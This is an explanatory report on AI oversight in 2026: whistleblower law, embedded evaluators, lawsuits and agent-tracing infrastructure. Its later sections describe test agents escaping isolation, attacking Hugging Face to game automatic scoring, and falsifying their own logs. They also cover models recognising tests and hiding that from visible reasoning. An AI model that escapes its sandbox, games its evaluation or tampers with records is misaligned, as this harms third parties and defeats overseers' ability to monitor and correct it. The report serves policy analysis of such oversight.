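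No federal law does the same. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if they can't show that anyone broke a law. Sayidali and her co-authors, who campaign for such protection, point out that this standard is broader than California's and that federal employees have worked under it for decades. As an example of the current gap, they say it's unclear whether any existing law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face attack and warned a government agency. The bill is aimed at reports to government and within companies, so it probably wouldn't have covered a disclosure to METR either.

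Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, Grassley also tried to pass his own bill in the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on 5 November. On 3 November, voters had given Democrats control of both chambers from January, when any bill that hasn't passed will have to be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of Congress were still negotiating what to add to the defence bill, and that another AI bill under revision would override only weaker state laws.

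Anthropic has privately promoted a draft federal law that would go further in overriding the states. By Wiblin's account, it would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. SB 53 protects employees who report that a company has broken such requirements, so without the requirements, employees could safely report less. After heavy public criticism, Anthropic said it will rewrite that part of the draft.

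## Outside checks on AI companies

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed addressed their open letter to oversight bodies inside the company. An outside forum must be able to see what an AI company is doing and impose consequences, and at the end of 2026 hardly anyone can do both well. Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI can see a lot but can't order either company to do anything. Courts and regulators can issue orders and fines but know much less about the models.

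| Who checks | What they can see | What they can publish | What they can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Internal tools, data and staff, with some exceptions | Its own reports, after limited redactions | Nothing |
| Four assessors, at OpenAI | Material and staff that OpenAI agrees to for each task | Their findings, after redactions | Nothing |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Whatever each company agrees to | Whatever each company agrees to | Nothing |
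| California's attorney general, through the courts | Published safety plans, and whatever subpoenas and court orders obtain | Complaints and evidence filed in court | Penalties, changes to the business and loss of profits, if a judge agrees |
| New York, from January 2027 | Safety plans and reports of incidents | Annual reports | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |
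| The European Commission | Documents and models it asks for | Whatever confidentiality rules allow | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual sales, and removal of a model from the EU market |

"Nothing" here means no formal power. Evaluators can still cause bad publicity, which Bovens counts as a consequence.

### Testing a model just before release

Until recently, outsiders mostly examined models shortly before public release. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of abilities such as hacking and deceiving overseers.

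These tests are often rushed. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five working days to examine its Astra model. SecureBio got four and had to narrow its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

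Kokotajlo refused OpenAI's terms when he left, but few evaluators are in a position to do the same. An evaluator that turns down four days of testing may get none, and the company can invite another evaluator instead.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes three limits of testing a finished model that more time wouldn't remove. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, for example by sabotaging its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. And a model may behave well because it recognises a test. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it tests whether models secretly work against their developers and wants to become an embedded evaluator. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on experimental models,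 which supports the point about harm before release.

### Six evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun giving a team from METR access much like an employee's. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR staff received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

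Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture from the six independent evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company fears leaks of architectural details because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details when there is a good enough reason. The six evaluators do not share their work with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

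Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, for instance, needs Anthropic's approval before publishing anything.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work. But companies give it access and free use of their models, and METR has disclosed that this "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship". Under Gujarat's old system, a strict auditor could lose a fee, whereas METR would lose the access its research depends on if Anthropic stopped inviting it in.

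Anthropic has also brought in the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Accenture already helps another part of Anthropic promote its products to businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict of interest. Arthur Andersen was in a similar position at Enron, where it earned more from other services than from the audit.

Anthropic compares the scheme to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits the parallel isn't perfect. Banks get far more examiners, who work for a regulator that can penalise the bank, while METR can only report to its readers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says six people can't audit a frontier AI lab because they would spend most of their time keeping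 up with its documents. Krell offers no evidence about METR in particular, but six people will have to leave a great deal unread.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November. METR will look for unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for its results. Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI runs on trained models. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside a model as it works, will help monitor training.

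The fourth assessor, Apollo Research, will send six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims Apollo will assess: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests don't provoke them to try, that they haven't tried during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

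Precise claims make it clear what evidence would disprove them. But an assessor who checks only the agreed claims could end up like the lawyers in the car-seat example, who correctly answered the only question they were asked.

Two months earlier, more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that gives a standard for judging these terms. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

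| Condition in the letter | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access like that of senior risk staff, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties | Close to this, but Anthropic also withholds model architecture | Only agreed models, claims and periods |
| Candid one-to-one talks with relevant staff | Yes, outside the withheld categories | Only with staff whom OpenAI selects |
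| Redaction only to protect interests such as security, privacy and trade secrets | Only in categories agreed beforehand, and METR can criticise the redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain the effect |

The signatories also want evaluators to have no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings. METR appears to meet both conditions, but Accenture probably doesn't meet the first, because it does other work for Anthropic. Goodfire's independence is also questionable, since its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

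OpenAI does well on another condition, that companies should bring in several organisations with different expertise. Neither company's arrangement fully protects an evaluator that reaches unwelcome conclusions, because each company decides whom to invite next time. The letter itself would let a company choose its evaluator and pay it an ordinary fee. This is a weaker safeguard than the one in the Gujarat trial, where the researchers assigned the auditors and paid them from a central fund.

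### The charge that OpenAI broke its promise

In September, Sam Altman pledged that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Critics say the November terms fall far short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff message each other. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly.

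Suppose an engineer whom OpenAI hasn't approved for contact wants to tell Apollo that her team ignored an alarm. Under Apollo's terms, it has to inform OpenAI before it can have a substantive conversation with her. It then can't publish what she said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. There is a reasonable case for requiring confirmation, since an employee may be mistaken, but an engineer who fears for her job probably wouldn't come forward on these terms.

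Auditors need to talk to people at AI companies because documents alone may not reveal what to look for. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around thirty AI companies, makes this point to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* He argues that auditors need access to people above all, and that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none.

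Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it is giving assessors "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models, and that it expects these relationships to deepen. It says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and ask the company for statements about things they have learned informally. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step.

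The critics are right about the pledge. An employee doesn't normally need approval to talk to a colleague, so this isn't employee-like access. But it is still more access than outsiders had when they tested a finished model for a few days. Apollo is also allowed to describe the limits of its work, which lets readers judge how much to rely on its conclusions.

### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR had already used deep access to Anthropic's records to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, working there from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said this study was separate from the embedded scheme and began well before it. METR saw scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power, and Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying it conducted about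 fifteen interviews.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index combining scores on many tests, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

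METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Staff using the newest internal model said in informal polls that it made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

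METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic issued in August. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

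*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic's public and private accounts of the speed-up from AI differed. Anthropic publicly described the speed-up as significant but still less than twofold. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement matched the central estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain Anthropic was. Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed these omissions.

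The public can't check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader right than it has over the embedded team's reports. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

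McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. That is a serious reason, although Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had its own interest in keeping the details from competitors.

Heavy redaction can be avoided. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in an earlier METR study of whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. Evidence about dangerous behaviour may be easier to publish than evidence about how to build better models faster.

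METR's findings gave nobody the power to slow Anthropic down. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Congress could then see the evidence the public can't and pass a law in response.

### Promises and laws

On 29 September 2026, President Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed. The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The Accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks these promises faces no legal penalty. ITPro notes that OpenAI linked its November agreements to the Accord. But Altman had promised embedded evaluators more than two weeks before the Accord was announced, so it is hard to tell whether the Accord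 made any difference.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety plan and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

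The European Union can impose much larger fines. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general AI models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, have independent experts test a model, and require a company to withdraw it from the EU market.

The size of a fine matters because the fine deters a violation only if the chance of paying it times its size (p × s) exceeds the gain from the violation (g). A company with annual sales of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. A $1 million fine, even if the company were certain to pay it, would deter only violations that gain less than $1 million. A fine of 3 per cent of annual sales would be $1.5 billion, and even a one-in-ten chance of paying it would deter violations that gain less than $150 million.

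None of this guarantees an independent audit. NPR reported around the start of October that no law required third-party evaluations, and that the EU's AI Act only recommends them. Two California bills introduced in 2025 proposed ways to build an auditing profession. SB 813 would have the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and originally offered certified developers some protection against lawsuits. AB 1405 would have auditors enrol with a state agency, which would accept reports of auditor misconduct. If developers could choose among certifiers, as factories in Gujarat chose their auditors, they would have a reason to pick the most lenient one. The state would have to recheck the certifiers' work to prevent this.

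The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), led by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed four levels of assurance for audits. At the lowest level, auditors run limited tests over a short period, much as most evaluators do now. At the highest, they would check a company continuously and thoroughly enough to detect deliberate deception, so that countries could rely on the results in a treaty. The public could learn from an audit's level how much the audit could have found, and not only that it took place.

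A badly drafted requirement can achieve very little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of automated hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' practices much.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on the day the company announced its four assessors. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped from their test environment in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and that the company misled the public by claiming to test its models under strict control.

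According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all of them. The state says its subpoenas produced mainly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

The state relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, here meaning conduct that endangers the public. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the risky ones, and pay civil penalties. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so if a court counted only 80 incidents, the penalties would total at most $200,000.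 The court could count many more violations if it found that OpenAI had misled its customers, but an order to change the company's practices would probably matter most.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

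If other companies have the same problem, it may be very hard to prevent. That could help OpenAI's defence, but it wouldn't show that OpenAI was right to go ahead with the tests. Thompson rejected a similar excuse, that anyone else in the job would have done the same. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* notes that OpenAI itself had called the attack a "warning shot" and said that agents could now work around technical controls. Those statements support the claim of danger, but they don't establish what OpenAI knew before July or whether its earlier assurances were false.

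A court can order OpenAI to hand over documents and make its executives testify under oath, which none of the four assessors can do. But a judgment may take years, and by then OpenAI will have replaced the models involved.

### What self-policing can do

California's strained dealings with OpenAI help explain why some people prefer voluntary arrangements. The state says its subpoenas obtained very little. METR had no legal power over Anthropic, yet it received confidential data and met often with two researchers who knew the subject well. A company that invites an evaluator may help it understand the evidence, while a company being sued has reason to say as little as possible.

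Voluntary arrangements can also change faster than laws. If a legislature had required the tests used in 2024, companies might still be running those tests after models had learned to recognise them. And companies have their own reasons to want effective checks, because an AI agent that escapes can damage its developer's systems and reputation.

People can police themselves for centuries, as Ostrom's villages did. In Törbel, the villagers shared the pasture, so the people who made the rules also suffered if the grass ran out. Hugging Face, by contrast, had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents. The villagers could also fine a neighbour who broke the rules, whereas a company that accepts a voluntary check can later withdraw from it or narrow it. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and OpenAI narrowed its terms for evaluators between September and November.

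Evaluators can also do their work well and still change nothing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may not achieve much if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

### Too few auditors and unreliable tests

Legislators who wanted to require audits would struggle to find enough auditors. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations evaluate AI systems. Most people with the necessary skills have worked with the companies or know people there. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

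Embedding evaluators in AI companies could strengthen these ties. Chiodo expects evaluators to go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and find it harder to criticise people who have become almost friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Community ties could then weaken accountability, because the evaluator starts to care about the people she is supposed to question. Rotating evaluators, as Olken suggested for auditors in Java, would reduce this problem, but the profession is small and there are few people to rotate.

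Even an impartial evaluator has to rely on immature tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about a model outside the settings of the test. In August, Transluce reported that frontier models behaved slightly differently depending on whom they thought they were talking to, and tended to answer AI lab employees more cautiously. The problem looks similar to that of Gujarat's factories, which could turn on their filters for an inspection, except that an AI evaluator may not be able to arrange an unannounced visit. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models no longer reveal in their visible reasoning that they have recognised the person they are talking to.

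The tests have some value. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks to pursue long-term goals, but evaluators would need to test this again for each new model.

It is also unclear who should pay. Donors can lose interest, and a company that pays its evaluator may expect something in return. Governments could charge every developer a levy and let a public body assign the evaluators, as in Gujarat. A levy of 0.1 per cent on annual sales of $50 billion would raise $50 million a year. Neither Anthropic's scheme nor OpenAI's works this way.

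### Rival states

California can sue OpenAI because both are subject to the same courts, but there is no court above the United States and China that could make either one slow down. After a summit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, Axios reported. The talks may help them understand each other, but neither country can fine the other for breaking an agreement.

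The two countries resemble Hume's neighbours more than his thousand owners in that there are only two of them, they know each other, and they will certainly meet again, so each could make its own restraint depend on the other's. But Hume's neighbours could see whether the ditch was getting deeper, while a government can't easily see what a company is training in another country's data centre. Each side would have to admit inspectors it doesn't control or find a way to check from a distance. AVERI designed its highest level of assurance for this situation, but even METR's six staff at Anthropic, who work there with the company's consent, don't have access to everything.

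## Tracing responsibility for the actions of AI agents

Even an evaluator with full access to an AI company may struggle to tell which of its agents took an action, or on whose behalf. Villagers know their shepherd by sight and expect him to be there next year, but a company can start a thousand copies of an AI agent in an afternoon and shut them all down that night. A customer cheated by one copy can't shun it or warn his neighbours about it, because he will probably never meet that copy again. The copy may not even have a lasting name, which makes it harder to trace than an online trader with a pseudonym that is easy to replace.

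Ordinary methods of accountability also work poorly on the agent itself. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that AI agents are not legal entities. An agent owns nothing, so a fine works only if it reaches someone who can pay it and change what the agent does. Switching off the copy that did the damage doesn't restrain the other copies. Unlike a court dealing with a crowd of people, though, a developer can change every copy it controls by retraining or withdrawing the model.

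### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 later attacked Hugging Face.

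Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public with more safeguards. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many had tasks they couldn't complete by the permitted method, and they were looking for a way to fool the automatic scoring. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face to find out from its files how the scoring worked.

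OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to agents misusing an internal service during an earlier test. They decide not to stop the test. |
| 5 July | A second alert shows that agents have taken control of the service. OpenAI takes it offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests. |
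| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A new alert reports unusual activity inside OpenAI. |
| 20 July | The two companies compare what they have found and connect the attack to OpenAI's agents. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

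Connecting the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI took nine days. Hugging Face had quickly worked out that an AI agent system was responsible and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that the company didn't know which model was behind them. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without a suspect, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

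The two companies made the connection by matching their records. OpenAI found Hugging Face logins among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because an attacker had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI system in its own investigation. The connection was partly luck, because the alert on 19 July concerned activity that had played no part in the attack. It also depended on OpenAI contacting Hugging Face, which an operator who wanted to stay hidden would not have done.

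OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the attack. One of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages in late May, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of this in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. This is the problem of many hands among the staff. Better labels on the agents would not have solved it, because OpenAI knew on 27 June that its own test was causing the trouble, and the responders on duty advised that the test could continue.

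### An identifier for each agent

Researchers have proposed a chain of records that would make this kind of tracing routine. It would connect an act to a particular agent, the agent to whoever authorised it, and that authority to someone who can be held liable, with logs to show what happened in between. If each of these four links worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, an investigator could follow the whole chain about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). If one link worked only one time in ten, the investigator would succeed about 7 per cent of the time, and making the other three perfect would raise that only to 10 per cent.

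Tracing responsibility starts with an identifier. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested that a unique identifier could connect an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer (the company that runs it). *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposed giving one to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, much as each aircraft has its own registration as well as a model name. Separate identifiers matter because two copies of the same model may work for different people and have different tools. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) notes that agents from the same release have the same fingerprint, computed from the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), so the fingerprint can identify the group but not the individual agent.

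An identifier could also link an agent to the agents it starts. Suppose an agent splits a fraud into ten harmless-looking tasks and starts a new agent for each. Someone who sees only one task has no reason to be suspicious, but if all ten agents carry the original agent's identifier, an investigator can see that the tasks belong together.

The link breaks if an agent steals an identifier or doesn't carry one. A fraudster has no reason to label his agents, so shops and banks would have to turn unlabelled agents away. Chan and colleagues think this would be difficult for a service that also deals with ordinary software, which has no such identifiers. Certificates attached to an identifier could also be worthless. They cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking anything. One study found that TRUSTe-certified websites were less trustworthy than uncertified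 ones.

The agents in the July incident faced the same problem among themselves. They chose their own names, and on 13 July one of them announced that it had accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 agents then adopted a way of signing messages so that others could verify the sender, and they sent 429 signed messages. METR found one agent that seemed to trust a signature without checking it. Even a valid signature showed only that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name, so an outsider could not use it to identify the company running the agent.

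Identifiers threaten privacy when other people record what an agent does under them. Someone who obtained those records could learn which bank and clinic a person's agent visits, and pick out rich or vulnerable targets. A person could use a different identifier for each service, but then an agent that cheated five services would look like five agents.

### Proof of who authorised it

For the second link, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for outsiders to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action. The scheme extends the systems people already use to give an app access to their calendar. A traveller could authorise an agent to buy a flight from certain booking sites up to a spending limit, and the site could check the limit itself instead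 of trusting the agent to respect it.

AI agents often log in as the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation, because the website can't tell the agent from the person. If an unwanted order arrives, neither the seller nor the customer can easily show who placed it. The paper proposes a digital pass that names both the user and the agent.

Running several copies of an AI agent makes spending limits harder to enforce. Suppose a firm lets its purchasing agent spend $500 per order and $2,000 a month, and ten copies each place a $500 order at once. If the system checks each order only against the month's earlier spending, all ten can pass, for a total of $5,000. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that sets the money aside before approving each order, so only the first four would go through. It also checks the agent against the same organisational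 record that governs what human staff may do.

This link can fail when an agent obtains a genuine permission that belongs to someone else. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's logins, which had been left exposed online, so a record of those logins would have pointed first to their innocent owners. A valid permission also does not show that the person who gave it wanted what the agent did with it. OpenAI had authorised its agents to take a test, not to attack another company.

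The seller also learns more about the customer than it may need to. Chan and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead prove only that some real person is responsible for it. A trusted intermediary would hold the person's name and release it for good reason, much as internet providers can identify a subscriber in a criminal investigation. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a good reason, and a thief who broke into the intermediary's records would get every name at once.

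### Logs that the agent cannot rewrite

The July investigation depended heavily on logs. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded individual agents' actions and written reasoning. With the fullest set of transcripts, the investigators could trace almost any message on the agents' board to the agent that posted it.

Until early July, many of OpenAI's agents shared a single login by design, so a record of that login could show that an agent had used a service but not which agent. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and in about 7 per cent of them the agent had replaced part of the record with false content. METR saw only small, obvious tests of this but couldn't rule out subtler changes. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they wanted to deceive the automatic scorer and rarely thought about hiding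 from people.

An agent that can edit its own log could hide what it did, like a treasurer who keeps a society's only copy of the receipts. It is safer for someone else to keep a second record that the agent cannot access. Hugging Face's records served this purpose in July, although nobody had planned it.

A complete log can still be too long for people to read. People would have taken far longer than six days to read the transcripts, so METR had to rely on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR found that they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one of their reports didn't make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. METR didn't catch the analysing agents lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

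Logs probably reduce privacy more than any other link does. An agent that handles someone's email, shopping and medical appointments creates a detailed record of that person's life. Chan and colleagues describe checking an agent's log without exposing its contents as an open problem. A company could delete ordinary logs after a few weeks, but an investigator who learned of a harm after that would have no logs to examine.

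### Someone who can be made to pay

The last link is a person or company that the law can hold liable. Chan and colleagues compare this link to a number plate, which connects a car to a registered person without revealing that person's name to everyone on the road. Several parties might share responsibility for an agent, including the employee who used it, the manager who reviewed its work and the company that employed them both. An insurer could also agree to take responsibility for it.

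Identifying everyone involved doesn't settle who should pay. Suppose a travel agency's AI agent books 300 hotel rooms by mistake. The agency may blame the software firm that built the agent, and the firm may blame the developer of the underlying model. Each could be partly right. Responsibility for the Hugging Face attack was easier to assign, because OpenAI had developed the models, run the agents and set the tasks. Even so, The Record expected the attack to raise questions about liability, and California's suit against OpenAI may settle some of them.

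The link can fail completely if someone downloads a freely available model and runs it at home, because no company is there to keep a log or attach an identifier. Even if police find the user, he may be unable to pay for the damage, like Shavell's chemical store owner. Compulsory insurance would help with honest users, as it does with drivers, but the worst offenders wouldn't buy it.

Requiring a legal name behind every agent would also affect people who have done nothing wrong. For example, an employee who used an agent to send evidence of fraud to a regulator would be safer if her employer couldn't find out whose agent it was. Chan and colleagues conclude that tying agents to legal identities may not suit every use. Such a requirement is easier to justify for an agent that moves money than for one that looks up train times.

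Companies have begun to build parts of this chain. *Provable Authority* lists agent payment systems from Google, Visa, and OpenAI with Stripe. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (November 2025) said it was too early to tell whether such schemes would work at scale. Payments are a promising place to begin because buyers and sellers both want a receipt, but payment systems would not cover the agents in July, which weren't buying anything.

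### When many copies act together

Tracing helps after an agent has done harm. Developers also try to prevent harm by training a model to behave well. Since all copies of the model have had the same training, a thousand of them might be expected to behave as well as one. Researchers have tested this by having language models play versions of the games described earlier.

An early example was GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues presented in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents shared a lake that could hold 100 tonnes of fish. The stock left at the end of each month doubled, up to that maximum, so the group could take 50 tonnes a month indefinitely. Most of the models they tested destroyed the stock, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Agents did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did. Much stronger models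 have since replaced these, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

More capable models aren't necessarily more cooperative. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado, 2025) had models decide whether to contribute to a common pool. GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time, while o1, which works through a problem before answering, contributed 20 per cent. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) found something similar when agents could choose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't. Some ordinary models kept cooperation high, but reasoning models such as o1 often took advantage of the others.

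Groups of agents can also develop norms that nobody gave them. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues repeatedly paired agents within groups of 24 to 200 and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name from a list. The agents remembered only their own recent rounds, yet whole groups settled on one name. Groups could strongly favour a particular name even when agents tested alone showed no preference, and a committed minority could switch a group to another name. Testing one copy of a model therefore may not reveal what a group of copies will do.

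The July incident involved far more agents than these games, though it was not an experiment. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. Many had written that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some had questioned whether it was ethical. One explained its decision by noting that its task was impossible and that there were "peers doing it". Hume had said that other people's injustice tempts us to imitate it.

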